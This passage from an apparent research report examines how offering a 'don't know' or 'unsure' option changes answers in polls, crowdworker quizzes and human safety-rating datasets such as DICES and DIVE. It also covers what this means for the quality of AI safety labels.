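A one-point shift is only weak support for Krosnick, because the balance would have moved little even if the extra answers were coin tosses. If 68% of people with an opinion support a policy and the other 15% of the sample toss coins, overall support is 65.3%, only 2.7 points lower. A one-point shift is what we would see if a little over a third of the would-be "don't knows" tossed coins and the rest answered like everyone else.

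Elkjær and Wlezien arrive at a similar estimate, that 37% of the would-be "don't knows" answered at random. They treat the rest as satisficers, who had a preference but would have clicked "don't know" given the chance. The method assumes that these satisficers would have split the same way as the people who gave an opinion. It is also imprecise, because the one-point shift has a margin of error of more than a point. By the rough arithmetic above, the share who were guessing could be anywhere from zero to about four in five.

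The estimated rate of guessing was much higher among participants who knew less about politics. The researchers ended the survey with five factual questions about politics. Among participants who got at most one right, they estimate that 73% of those who would have chosen "don't know" were guessing when they didn't have that option. Among those who got four or five right, the estimate was 4%. On the estate tax, the least informed split almost evenly between keeping and abolishing it when they had no "don't know" option. With the option, 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep it, a shift of ten points. The shifts were 7.2 points on abortion and 5.6 points on an infrastructure bill, while the answers of the well-informed hardly changed on any of these three issues. On capital gains tax, border security and vaccine mandates, however, the answers of the least informed did not shift in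 the way that guessing predicts.

Coin-tossing may not explain all of the ten points either. About 56% of the least informed chose "don't know" on the estate tax. If they had all tossed a coin on the other form, 45% of the whole group would have favoured keeping the tax (44% × 39 plus 56% × 50), a shift of six points. The remaining four points may be chance, since the margin of error on the ten is more than eight. But Elkjær and Wlezien also mention a third possibility, that people without a settled opinion answer from whatever the question brings to mind. Someone who knows nothing about the estate tax might suppose from its name that rich people pay it, and decide to keep it.

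This third kind of answer could be common in safety rating. A rater who doesn't know whether a dose is safe for a dog may notice the word "overdose" in the reply's warning and click "unsafe". Because she isn't guessing at random, she would probably click "unsafe" again a month later, so her label would pass the consistency test that Krosnick and his colleagues applied to the election panel. But the developer would learn more from it about the reply's wording than about the dose.

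Elkjær and Wlezien also asked participants how sure they were of each answer, on a scale from 1 ("not sure at all") to 4 ("extremely sure"). On the estate tax, the average was 3.0 without the "don't know" option and 3.39 with it. If the option affected only the people who chose it, people who would have chosen it must have averaged about 2.4 when it was missing, between "not very sure" and "fairly sure". Elkjær and Wlezien count this against satisficing theory, which does not predict such a difference. The evidence seems weaker than they suggest, because people also feel less sure about the difficult questions that tempt them to save effort. An average of 2.4 would fit a mixture of people with weak opinions and people with none.

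### Whether removing the option makes people think

If people choose "don't know" to save effort, as satisficing theory suggests, a questionnaire that offers the option should take less time to complete, and removing it should make some people slow down and think. Van de Maat (2019), in *Public opinion without opinions?*, tested this with 5,728 members of a Dutch online panel, who answered 14 questions on one of four forms.

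| Form | Non-answers, % | Average total time, seconds | Chose the midpoint on European unification, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't know" in the question and among the options | 16 | 196 | 18 |
| "Don't know" among the options only | 14 | 186 | 19 |
| Skipping allowed, no "don't know" | 1 | 183 | 31 |
| Forced choice | 0 | 181 | 27 |

People who had to choose an answer took no longer than the rest. Only the form that mentioned "don't know" twice differed significantly from the others in completion time, and it also had more text to read. If "don't know" answers had taken half as long as other answers, the second form should have taken about 13 seconds less than the third. It took 3 seconds more, a difference that could be due to chance.

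Van de Maat concludes that respondents chose "don't know" after careful thought. The response times at least suggest that removing the option didn't make many people think harder. The extra answers may still be useful, since someone with an opinion can report it as quickly as they can click "don't know". As in the American experiment, the balance among those who gave an opinion hardly changed between versions of the question, and the share of "don't know" answers varied with the topic. It was 35% to 39% for a statement that the United Nations has too little power.

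Reading time could be a better guide in safety work than in polling, because a poll question is one or two sentences long, while a rater may have to read a whole conversation. If raters who press "unsure" have spent four seconds on a 600-word exchange, the developer can conclude that they didn't read it, whatever they might have clicked on a form without that option.

### Doubt in the middle of the scale

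The last column of the Dutch table shows that some unsure respondents choose the midpoint when a form has no "don't know" option. On European unification, one of four topics with a seven-point scale, 18% and 19% chose the midpoint on the two forms with "don't know", compared with 31% and 27% on the two without it.

Pew Research Center's *How adding a ‘Don’t know’ response option can affect cross-national survey results* (2023) describes the same pattern in online panels in the United States and Australia. Pew, an American polling organisation, asked people how much confidence they had in various foreign leaders, and gave a random half the extra option "Never heard of this person". Adding the option lowered the share of Americans with "some confidence" in the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, from 34% to 20%, and the share with "not too much" from 42% to 25%. The shares with "a lot of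 confidence" or "no confidence at all" were about the same either way.

In Australia, Pew asked people to rate aspects of China on a five-point scale from "the best" to "the worst". When "Not sure" was available, the share who answered "average" fell from 47% to 33% for Chinese universities and from 40% to 27% for Chinese entertainment. The other ratings changed little.

The Modi answers also show why the balance of opinion can stay about the same when far fewer people give an opinion. Offering the option cut the two moderate categories by a total of 31 points, but the ratio of "some" to "not too much" stayed at about four to five. So on a form without the option, much of the moderate opinion about Modi came from people who have never heard of him, or who say they haven't when given the option.

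If safety raters behave like this, those who are unsure will choose scores near the middle of a five-point harm scale that has no "unsure" option. Adding the option should then have little effect on the number of replies rated 5, but it could greatly change the number rated 3 or higher. A developer who trains a classifier on the average score has a further problem, because a reply that nobody understood gets the same score as one that everybody considers moderately harmful.

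In *Middle Alternatives Revisited*, Sturgis, Roberts and Smith asked people what they meant by a middle answer. In 2008, interviewers asked about 3,100 people in Britain one question each, about either their satisfaction with the European Commission, the importance of nanotechnology or the merits of genetically modified food. The researchers chose these topics because they expected many people to have no opinion on them. Interviewers then asked anyone who picked the "neither/nor" answer whether they had an opinion "right in the middle" or no opinion at all. Depending on the topic, only 13% to 25% said they had an opinion in the middle, and most of the others said they had none.

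Sturgis and his co-authors call these answers "face-saving don't knows". Among people without an opinion, those with a degree were more likely than those with no qualifications to choose the middle answer rather than admit they didn't know. On the Commission and on modified food, the same was true of people with more interest in politics or science. Presumably they felt they ought to have an opinion. This fits poorly with satisficing theory, which predicts that less able and less motivated people will take shortcuts. The follow-up question may somewhat exaggerate the number of face-saving answers, since a person with a faint opinion might modestly agree that they "don't really have" one.

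In Britain, listing "don't know" among the answers barely reduced the share of people choosing the middle one. Later that year, interviewers repeated two of the questions with a new sample and showed a random half of it a card that included "don't know". The share choosing the middle answer fell from 24.7% to 23.9% on the question about the Commission and from 27.6% to 25% on the question about modified food.

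This seems to contradict the Dutch and Pew experiments, but the British respondents were talking to an interviewer, who recorded "don't know" whenever they volunteered it. When asked about the Commission, 24% volunteered it without seeing it on the card. Printing the words on the card therefore changed less than adding a button to a web form, where respondents have no other way to give that answer. The British respondents also had an interviewer to save face in front of. Safety raters at a screen are more like the web panels in both respects, so an "unsure" button would probably draw some doubtful answers away from a category such as "needs caution". It may draw fewer if raters know that somebody is checking their work, because choosing "unsure" looks more like a failure to judge than choosing "needs caution" does. Asking raters who choose the middle category whether the reply is moderately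 risky or they can't tell would show how many of them are in doubt.

### The self-driving car and the missing answer

A form can also leave out answers other than "don't know". The Moral Machine was a website where people decided whom a self-driving car should kill when it could not save everyone. It collected 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people. Each decision was a choice between two accidents. In 2018 its creators reported that people preferred to save the young over the old, women over men, and people of high social status over people of low status.

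Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that people expressed some of these preferences only because they had to choose between two accidents. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain simpler questions. One group had to say, for instance, whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The other group could also choose to treat men and women equally. In the first group, 87.7% chose to save women, while 97.9% of the second group chose equal treatment.

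Both results can be accurate. In terms of Guerdan and colleagues' model, nearly everyone regarded the two sexes as equally worth saving, but when forced to choose, they chose women 87.7% of the time. The preference for women was much weaker on the Moral Machine itself, where the two accidents could also differ in the number of victims, their ages and other features, so people who didn't care about gender could decide based on those. The simpler form gave them nothing else to decide on, so a slight preference was enough to produce a large majority. Much the same could happen to safety labels if most raters find both "safe" and "unsafe" defensible but share a slight lean towards "unsafe".

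In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, the website's creators, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, objected to the wording of the third answer. The first two answers mention killing, but "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally" does not. One could describe the same policy as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this objection and run a second study, in which the third answer was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Awad and colleagues point out that this change alone reduced the share choosing equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. On the gender question, though, 92.6% still chose equality.

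Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from sliders, one for each characteristic, that users of the website could set after 13 decisions. The middle of each slider meant that the characteristic should not count. Among 585,531 users, this equal treatment was the most common setting for gender and fitness, but not for age. Most users still favoured the young, whereas about 80% of people in Bigman and Gray's survey had wanted the young and the old treated equally. Social status was the only characteristic on which the sliders clearly contradicted the website's original results. Users had favoured high-status people in their decisions but set the slider to equality, and Awad and colleagues concede that this shows the value of letting people state such a preference. Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier decisions, which may have influenced where the user left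 it.

The two sides therefore agree that forced choice misrepresented views on social status. They disagree about age, where a worded option and an unlabelled midpoint produced different majorities. An "unsure" button would not have settled the matter, because someone who is sure that a car should ignore gender would have had to misreport that view as doubt.

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) point out in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that even "treat equally" is unclear, because a car that ignores gender could choose its victim at random, alternate between swerving and staying on course, or always stay on course. When they offered people these rules in place of "equally", people found always staying on course the most attractive. An option such as "depends on who is asking" would have the same problem on a safety form. It would record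 the rater's view more faithfully than "safe" or "unsafe", but the developer still wouldn't know how the chatbot should reply to a user it can't identify.

### From opinions to items

The distinction between stable opinions and invented ones matters much less in safety rating than in polling. A poll respondent may have held an opinion on abortion for decades, but a safety rater has no opinion on a particular reply until she reads it, so lacking a prior view is normal and does no harm. Her answer depends on whether she reads the reply properly and knows enough to judge it. The distinction matters more in descriptive rating, which asks for her own view.

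The closest parallel to a lay rater judging a drug dose is the least informed participant answering a question on the estate tax. Elkjær and Wlezien found that guessing by such people can distort comparisons between groups. On abortion and the infrastructure bill, it changed whether the least or the best informed group appeared more supportive. Suppose a developer compares specialists with lay raters on replies about medicines, and the specialists label 10% of them unsafe. If lay raters toss a coin on 40% of the replies and agree with the specialists about the rest, they will label 26% unsafe. The developer might conclude that the public is stricter than the experts, when the difference came from lay raters guessing about replies they didn't know how to judge.

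Opinion polls also understate the harm guessing would do in most safety work, because they tend to ask about issues that divide the public. If 68% of people with an opinion support a policy and 5% of the sample answer by coin toss, measured support falls by less than a point. In a batch of ordinary chatbot replies, perhaps 2% are unsafe. If raters toss a coin on 5% of the replies and label the rest correctly, and 2% of each group is unsafe, the measured rate is 4.4%, more than double the true one, and most of the "unsafe" labels come from coin tosses. If the raters instead click "safe" whenever they are in doubt, as the oil-spill voters seem to have defaulted to "against", the measured rate is 1.9%. That is close to the true rate, but the unsafe replies among the doubtful ones go into the training data as examples of safe behaviour.

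## Paid online workers: effort, incentives and hidden knowledge

Political scientists have used factual quizzes to find out how much people know when they answer "don't know", which opinion polls can't show because opinions have no correct answers. Safety ratings that apply a developer's written rule do have correct answers, at least in principle. When political scientists gave such a quiz to people who do small online tasks for money, as many safety raters do, the results differed from those for other respondents.

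### What "don't know" can hide

In 2011 Robert Luskin and John Bullock published two survey experiments on whether "don't know" answers conceal knowledge. They asked national random samples factual questions about politics and discouraged some respondents from saying "don't know". On multiple-choice questions this produced many more correct answers, but most of the increase came from lucky guesses. On open questions, where a blind guess almost never succeeds, the increase was real but small. *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys* describes a more direct test. Researchers asked people who had chosen "don't know" for their best guess, and the guesses were no better than chance.

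If safety raters were like these respondents, a developer would lose very little by offering "unsure". Suppose raters choose it for 150 replies that the written policy clearly settles. Without that option, they would label about 75 of these replies correctly and 75 wrongly, and the developer couldn't tell which were which.

In a 2021 replication, researchers asked 2,613 people five factual questions and randomly encouraged them either to guess or to say "don't know". The participants came from the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, an academic survey of Americans; Google Surveys, which showed short questionnaires to people browsing the web; and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks where researchers have bought many of their labels. The averages below come from the regressions in *Supplement for Mechanical Turk and the “Don’t Know” Option*.

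| Platform | "Don't know" answers out of five, with "don't know" encouraged | "Don't know" answers out of five, with guessing encouraged | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 0.91 | 0.58 | +0.30 |
| Congressional Election Study | 0.99 | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| Google Surveys | 1.03 | 0.91 | +0.03 |

The two ordinary survey groups behaved as Luskin and Bullock would have predicted. On Mechanical Turk, however, encouraging guesses removed 0.33 "don't know" answers per person and added 0.30 correct ones. Blind guessing would have added 0.11 with three answer choices per question, or 0.17 with two. Adjusting for the workers' sex, age, education and party leaves the gain at 0.31, so these don't explain the difference. At the same rate, 1,000 safety ratings would contain 66 fewer "unsure" answers and 60 more correct labels.

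The gain looks too large, because it implies that nine in ten of the extra answers were right. Workers encouraged to use "don't know" were right on only about 71% of the questions they did answer, and people who hold back answers they doubt should be right less often on those than on the answers they give. The 95% margin of error on the gain is about 0.17, so the true gain could be as low as 0.13, hardly more than luck would produce. Some of these workers probably did hide knowledge behind "don't know", but less than the average suggests.

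### Fear of mistakes

The researchers attribute this to the workers' experience on Mechanical Turk. Buyers there use attention checks and other quality controls, and workers learn that they lose money or future jobs when they make mistakes. "Don't know" then becomes the safe answer, even for someone who has a fairly good idea of the right one.

A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a worker gains g from a correct answer, loses c from a mistake, and neither gains nor loses from "unsure". If her chance of being right is p, she gains on average by answering when p × g is greater than (1 − p) × c, or when p is greater than c / (g + c). If she believes that she loses three times as much from a mistake as she gains from a correct answer, she will answer only when she is more than 75% sure. A rater who is 70% sure that the reply about sedating a dog breaks the rule will press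 "unsure". Out of 100 such clicks, the developer loses 70 correct labels and avoids 30 wrong ones.

The data only partly fit this account. Workers who habitually fall back on "don't know" should choose it more often than other people do when encouraged to, and the Mechanical Turk workers did not. They might still have been hiding knowledge if they also knew more than the others and so had fewer real gaps to admit. Their score of about 3.2 out of five when encouraged to guess, compared with 2.8 in the other groups, is consistent with that. But they may also follow instructions more closely than other respondents because a buyer can refuse to pay them. That would explain why the encouragement changed their behaviour more, although they would still have needed to know some of the answers already.

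Response times on Mechanical Turk did not change with the instruction. If making it less comfortable to decline had led workers to look up answers or think harder, they would be expected to take longer. The unchanged times are consistent with workers already having answers and holding them back. They count against Krosnick's satisficing account, although answering a quiz question takes far less work than judging a long conversation, so workers had less to avoid.

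### Paying raters to decline

A buyer can set pay so that raters earn the most by skipping items when they are unsure, and only then. Nihar Shah and Dengyong Zhou worked out one way to do this in *Double or Nothing* (2015). The buyer mixes a few unmarked test items with known answers into the batch, and the rater starts with a small bonus. The bonus doubles for each test item she gets right, stays the same for each one she skips, and falls to zero if she gets any wrong. With three test items and a starting bonus of 10 cents, two right answers and a skip pay 40 cents, three right answers pay 80 cents, and two right answers and a mistake pay nothing.

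Answering an item doubles a worker's bonus if she is right and reduces it to zero if she is wrong, while skipping leaves it unchanged. If p is her chance of being right, answering multiplies her bonus by 2p on average, so she maximizes her average payment by answering whenever p is above one half. This threshold is useless for a choice between "safe" and "unsafe", because one of the two answers always has at least a 50% chance of being right, so skipping never raises her average payment.

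The multiplier is 1 divided by the threshold, so the buyer can raise the threshold by using a smaller multiplier. For a threshold of 80%, the multiplier is 1.25. If a rater is 70% sure about the dog reply, answering would multiply her bonus by 0.875 on average, so she should press "unsure". If she is 90% sure, the average is 1.125, so she should answer. Shah and Zhou proved that only this kind of rule makes honest skipping the best strategy while paying no bonus to someone who gets every attempted test item wrong.

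A rater who answers "unsure" to every item keeps the starting bonus. If the buyer sets a maximum bonus of one dollar and a threshold of 80%, the starting bonus is 51 cents with three test items, which is generous for no work, and 11 cents with ten. But ten test items are hard on careful raters. A rater who answers all ten, with a 95% chance of being right on each, has a 60% chance of earning the dollar and a 40% chance of getting nothing. In safety work, she could also lose the bonus because the buyer's own answer was debatable.

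In experiments covering more than 900 pairs of workers and tasks, Shah and Zhou found significantly lower error rates under their rule, at the same cost or less. This improvement could have occurred without anyone working harder. Suppose a rater judges 70 replies with 95% accuracy and tosses a coin on another 30. She makes 18.5 errors per 100 labels on average. If she skips the 30 instead, her error rate drops to 5%, even though she knows no more and reads no more carefully. The developer still benefits because the random labels stay out of the training data, but it has to find someone else to judge those 30 replies.

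The rule works only if raters can't recognise the test items. Buyers need to be certain of the answers, so they are likely to choose obvious cases. A rater who finds a reply doubtful can then guess that it isn't a test, and the bonus no longer gives her a reason to be honest about it. A developer could avoid this by including replies that are hard for lay raters but easy for specialists, such as replies about drug doses that a vet has checked. But there is no answer key when the vet finds both answers defensible, or when the rating is descriptive.

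### The evidence that "unsure" doesn't invite laziness

Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, state that an "unsure" option "does not encourage satisficing". To record people's doubts about images of handwritten digits, they had 480 workers from Prolific answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits on every image. All the workers had the "unsure" option, so the study could not compare their effort with that of workers who lacked it. For the claim about satisficing, the paper cites a 2024 review by Eckman and colleagues, who had written only that "preliminary results" pointed this way, based on two studies from 2022.

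*Improving labeling through social science insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised experiment, and slides by Eckman, Beck and colleagues, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, describe its design. The researchers had 1,007 Prolific workers each label 20 tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. They tried three ways of asking the question, each with and without a "don't know" option. Fewer than 3% chose "don't know", according to the 2024 review, and the overall distribution of labels was the same with and without the option.

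The stable distribution adds little evidence, because an option that takes fewer than 3% of the answers can't lower any label's share by more than 3 points unless it also changes how people use the other labels. The two results don't measure effort, since a worker in a hurry can press "neither" twenty times whether or not the form includes "don't know". To learn whether the option made people careless, the researchers would have to compare the two halves on something like reading time, consistency or accuracy. Still, the low number is useful because it limits how often workers could have used the option as a shortcut.

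That may not be true of harder tasks. On the same platform, Elkjær and Wlezien's participants declined to answer 15% of policy questions. In the digit study, an average of 14% of raters pressed "unsure" at least once on an image of ordinary handwriting, and 42% did so on ambiguous computer-generated digits. These two figures are high partly because raters had ten chances to press it on every image. A developer can't use an experiment in which hardly anyone is unsure to predict what will happen when a third of its raters are unsure.

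In the other 2022 study, Elisa Bassignana and Barbara Plank let labellers flag their uncertainty while marking how the people and things named in a text were related. The labellers used the flag more often in some kinds of text, and a model trained on the labels made more mistakes on those same kinds. This is good evidence that the flags reflected difficulty, but weaker evidence about effort, because satisficing theory also predicts that people take more shortcuts on difficult items.

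A developer can use the link between "unsure" clicks and difficulty even if some of the clicks are lazy. *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"* (2021) examined 161 questions from 11 surveys and found that the share of people who said "don't know" explained about half of the variation in how confident the others were in their answers. If safety ratings follow the same pattern, then when 30% of raters press "unsure" on a reply, the labels from the other 70% are probably shaky too. The developer should then send the reply to a specialist instead of just counting the remaining votes.

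Pavlovic and her co-authors guarded against careless work by recruiting only workers whose past buyers had approved 99% to 100% of their jobs, and by excluding anyone who misread one of three perfectly clear digits. These precautions might themselves affect how people use "unsure". If the explanation for the Mechanical Turk results is correct, a near-perfect approval record selects people who are unusually good at avoiding mistakes, and some of them will avoid mistakes by declining to answer. Others may avoid "unsure" because they suspect that a buyer will see it as unfinished work. Strict quality control could therefore raise or lower the number of "unsure" answers, depending on what workers think will get them rejected.

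### Screens, order and ticking every answer

Other features of the form changed the labels in the 2022 experiment much more than the "don't know" option did. When all the labels were on one screen, workers called 41.3% of tweets hate speech. The figure was 46.6% when a separate question about hate speech came first, and 39.3% when that question came after one about offensive language. Workers also labelled the same middling tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after milder tweets and 33% of the time after more hateful ones. The slides call this only "some evidence", but if it holds for safety ratings, a rater who has just read ten sets of bomb instructions may be too lenient with the dog reply and may not feel any doubt that would make her press "unsure".

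In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) followed this up with 917 Prolific workers and 3,000 tweets. They randomly assigned each worker to one of five forms and collected three labels per tweet on each form. None of the comparisons involved an unsure option.

| Form | Offensive language, % | Hate speech, % |
|---|---|---|
| One screen per tweet, tick all that apply | 51.6 | 26.8 |
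| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8 | 29.6 |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5 | 28.2 |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4 | 33.5 |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0 | 31.8 |

The researchers then trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on the labels from each form. For offensive language, the model trained on the tick-all form did worst. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on offensive tweets and on the rest, was 77.2%, while the others scored between 79.2% and 80.2%. For hate speech, the scores ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%, with the tick-all form in the middle. BERT is now obsolete, and current classifiers may react differently to such labels, but a newer model would not remove the differences in the labels, because those came from people.

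Workers ticked both labels least often on the tick-all form. Survey researchers have found that people given a tick-all list tend to tick the first one or two answers that fit and pay less attention to the rest. The response sets that Guerdan and his co-authors recommend collecting from raters may therefore be too small.

Workers would be less likely to overlook a label if they were asked separately whether "safe" is reasonable and whether "unsafe" is. The digit study used separate questions for this reason. However, separate questions require more clicks and introduce a bias, because some people tend to say "yes" to any yes-or-no question. The higher percentages on Kern and his co-authors' two-screen forms could therefore mean that workers considered each label properly, or that they agreed too readily. The better scores for offensive language slightly favour the first explanation, but comparing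 the workers' labels with specialists' labels would be a stronger test.

Workers often disagreed about these tweets. Kern and his co-authors took the majority label for each tweet on each form and measured how well the forms agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For hate speech, pairs of forms scored between 0.48 and 0.60. Some of this disagreement would have appeared even with a single form, because each majority label came from only three workers. Yet a year earlier, very few workers had chosen "don't know" for tweets from the same collection. People can disagree widely about what is hateful while each feels sure, so a low "unsure" rate is not evidence that a safety policy is clear.

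### Signs of effort

To find out whether an unsure button makes raters try less hard, developers need to measure effort, but the usual measures work less well for safety labels than for surveys.

If the developer shuffles the items, tiredness should show up as a change in labelling over a session. In a 2024 study described by Eckman and colleagues, Beck and his co-authors found that workers flagged fewer tweets as hateful or offensive as the job went on, but couldn't establish why. In the experiment with five forms, workers labelled 59.0% of tweets offensive when they answered that question first, and 54.4% when they had already labelled the whole batch for hate speech. Kern and his co-authors suspect fatigue, though judging hate speech first may also have changed what workers considered merely offensive.

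These figures suggest that tired raters can save effort without an "unsure" button by no longer flagging things, which in safety rating would mean pressing "safe". Suppose a rater labels 1,000 replies, 2% of which are unsafe, and is too tired to read 100 of them. If she presses "safe" for those 100, about two unsafe replies get through, and the developer can't tell which replies went unread. If she presses "unsure", the developer can send them to someone else. Offering the button may therefore be better than leaving it out, even if it tempts a few more raters to skip reading.

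Survey researchers also look for straightlining, in which someone gives the same answer to every question. It is a poor sign of carelessness when most replies are harmless. If 2% of replies are unsafe, a perfectly careful rater who judges 50 of them has a 36% chance of pressing "safe" every time. A long run of "unsure" is more suspicious, because few batches consist entirely of doubtful cases.

Response times are easy to collect, but their average can hide careless answers. Raters who are really unsure tend to take longer than those with a firm judgement, while raters who click "unsure" to avoid effort take almost no time. If half the "unsure" answers take 5 seconds and the other half take 55, the average is 30 seconds, which may also be the average for "safe" and "unsafe". The developer would then see no difference in effort, even though half of the raters who chose "unsure" hadn't read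 the reply. The developer should look at the spread of times for each answer and compare replies of similar length. Eckman and colleagues report that when surveys showed messages asking people who clicked too fast to slow down, those people did slow down and did not quit more often. A developer could try such messages before deciding to remove the "unsure" button.

Test items come closest to measuring what the developer cares about, but the developer has to decide how to mark an "unsure". Raters will guess if it counts as a mistake, but if it doesn't count, they can pass by declining every difficult item. The developer can avoid both problems by asking for a best guess after each "unsure" and marking it separately, without penalty. If the guesses are about as good as chance, the raters had little hidden knowledge. If they are much better, the raters were either too cautious or saving effort,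 and response times may help to show which. With 150 guesses on two-way questions, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a moderate amount of hidden knowledge.

Even honest, attentive raters can report only the doubts they notice. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) tested vague standards, incomplete rules and full rules on 307 annotators and offered half of them an extra payment. Clear rules and higher pay both improved performance. The average annotator labelled 79% of the items correctly, with individual scores ranging from 41% to 99%. Yet 89% of the annotators said afterwards that the task was not difficult. Many of the wrong labels must therefore have come from people who did not find the task difficult and would have had little reason to press "unsure".

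## Safety datasets that record "unsure" answers

A few research groups have published safety ratings from people who could answer "unsure". These raters judged chatbot conversations, AI-generated images and harmful requests, so their answers are closer to a developer's own data than opinion polls or quizzes are. But none of the datasets has a comparison group that had to choose between "safe" and "unsafe", so they can't show what the unsure raters would have said without the option. The datasets do show how often raters are unsure, sometimes what they are unsure about, and how much the results depend on analysts' later decisions.

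### One label from sixteen questions

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides two sets of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In the smaller set, 123 American raters each judged all 350 conversations. In the larger set, 173 raters in the United States and India each judged only some of the 990 conversations.

Raters of the smaller set read up to five turns of conversation and judged the chatbot's last reply. They first noted whether the conversation was in English, comprehensible and on a topic they knew. They then answered sixteen safety questions in five groups, which covered content that could directly help someone do serious and immediate harm, content that incites hatred, demonstrably false or outdated theories, political controversy, and breaches of policy such as promoting a brand. The possible answers were "No" (safe),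 "Yes" (unsafe) and "Unsure".

Aroyo and her co-authors then reduced each rater's sixteen answers to one label per conversation. The label is "unsafe" if any answer is "Yes", "unsure" if there is no "Yes" but at least one "Unsure", and "safe" if all sixteen are "No". After excluding 19 raters, they had 36,400 labels, of which just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

Prevalence is 33% if "unsure" counts as safe, about 35% if an analyst drops it, 36% if it counts as half unsafe and 39% if it counts as unsafe. The researchers chose the conversations so that about half already had an "unsafe" label from earlier raters, so these figures don't measure the chatbot's normal rate of misbehaviour.

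The 6% also depends heavily on the rule for combining answers. A rater who pressed "Yes" once and "Unsure" five times counts as "unsafe", so the label doesn't show that she had doubts. But a single "Unsure" alongside fifteen "No" answers is enough to make the label "unsure". About 9% of the labels without a "Yes" are "unsure". The share of "Unsure" among the individual answers behind those labels without a "Yes" could be as low as 0.6%, if each unsure rater had doubts about just one question, or as high as 9%, if they were unsure about all sixteen.

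A longer form produces more "unsure" labels under this rule. Suppose a rater never presses "Yes" and has a 0.6% chance of pressing "Unsure" on each question, independently of the others. About 9% of her labels will be "unsure" with 16 questions, and about 13% with 24, the number on the form for the larger set. A developer that adds questions to a form could easily mistake this increase for a drop in its raters' certainty.

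Breaking down the "unsure" answers by question would reveal more about what the raters meant. On the misinformation question, "unsure" probably means that the rater doesn't know whether a claim is false, which a fact-checker could settle. On the question about hatred, a rater may well know everything relevant and find both answers defensible. The paper charts the labels by the raters' gender and ethnic group, but it doesn't break down the "unsure" answers by question or by severity of harm. Other researchers can calculate both breakdowns because the dataset includes the answers to the individual questions and experts' ratings of severity. They could also check how often unsure raters said the topic was unfamiliar.

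In-house safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of them. In most of these cases (30% of all conversations), the experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe". Unsure answers probably explain little of this gap. On average, only about six of the 104 raters were unsure about a conversation, so most of those who differed from the experts had given a definite answer. Counting the unsure raters as "unsafe" would change the majority only where the vote was already close.

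The recode rule has more influence on projects of ordinary size because most labelling tasks use only three to five raters per conversation, according to Aroyo and colleagues. If 6% of labels are "unsure", up to 27% of conversations with five raters would have at least one "unsure" vote, and a single vote can decide the result.

### Leaving out careless raters

Aroyo and colleagues excluded 15% of the raters in the smaller set and 8% in the larger one, for reasons that included working suspiciously fast and giving every conversation the same label. The median time per conversation was 120 seconds. The smaller set requires 5,600 safety answers from each person, which takes nearly 12 hours at that pace. The researchers calculated how often each rater took less than a half, a third and a quarter of the median time, and they treated a large number of very fast ratings as a sign of inattention.

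Earlier raters had found about half of these conversations unsafe, so someone who gave 350 identical labels probably wasn't working carefully. But the same check also removes anyone who always chose "Unsure", and the speed check removes people who chose it without reading. The 6% was therefore measured after the laziest users of the option had been excluded, so it isn't evidence that an "unsure" button doesn't invite laziness.

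The choice of raters can also affect the share of "unsafe" labels more than the recode rule does. The 19 excluded raters supplied 6,650 of the original 43,050 labels. Depending on their answers, the share before the exclusions could have been from 28% to 43%, a wider range than the 33% to 39% from recoding. If most of them pressed "No" to save time, excluding them raised the share.

Later analyses don't all describe the same group of raters. *GRASP* (2023), which studies how much members of a demographic group agree with each other, uses the 104 raters who passed the checks. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, describe 112 raters for the same 350 conversations, apparently including at least eight of the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had excluded. Agreement figures from the two papers may therefore differ even if both treat "unsure" the same way.

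### Images and the reasons for doubt

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked raters why they were unsure. Their dataset, DIVE, has about 32 ratings for each of 1,000 images that people had generated with AI from harmless-sounding prompts such as "beautiful secretary". The 637 raters came from 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity. They rated how harmful or offensive they found each image, and how harmful others might find it, on a five-point scale from "Not at all harmful" to "Completely harmful". They could answer "Unsure" to either question.

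A rater who was unsure about her own view then saw three possible reasons: she couldn't make sense of the image (for instance, because its quality was bad), she lacked the relevant cultural context, or she had some other reason, which she had to type in. The paper does not report how often raters chose each one.

The first two reasons both describe missing information, which is what the researchers had in mind when they added the option. A rater who understands the image but finds it both harmless and offensive, or who can't tell where "harmful" begins, has to choose "other" and write an explanation. A rater who pressed "Unsure" to save effort will probably pick one of the first two reasons, because neither requires typing. The list therefore probably undercounts people who are torn and hides careless answers among those about image quality and culture. A fourth choice, such as "I can see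 good arguments both ways", would fix the first problem.

An "unsure" answer isn't safe to drop even when the rater's reason was image quality, because some raters found badly generated images disturbing in themselves. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the project, describes comments from women that mention disturbing distortions alongside violence, sexual content and stereotypes.

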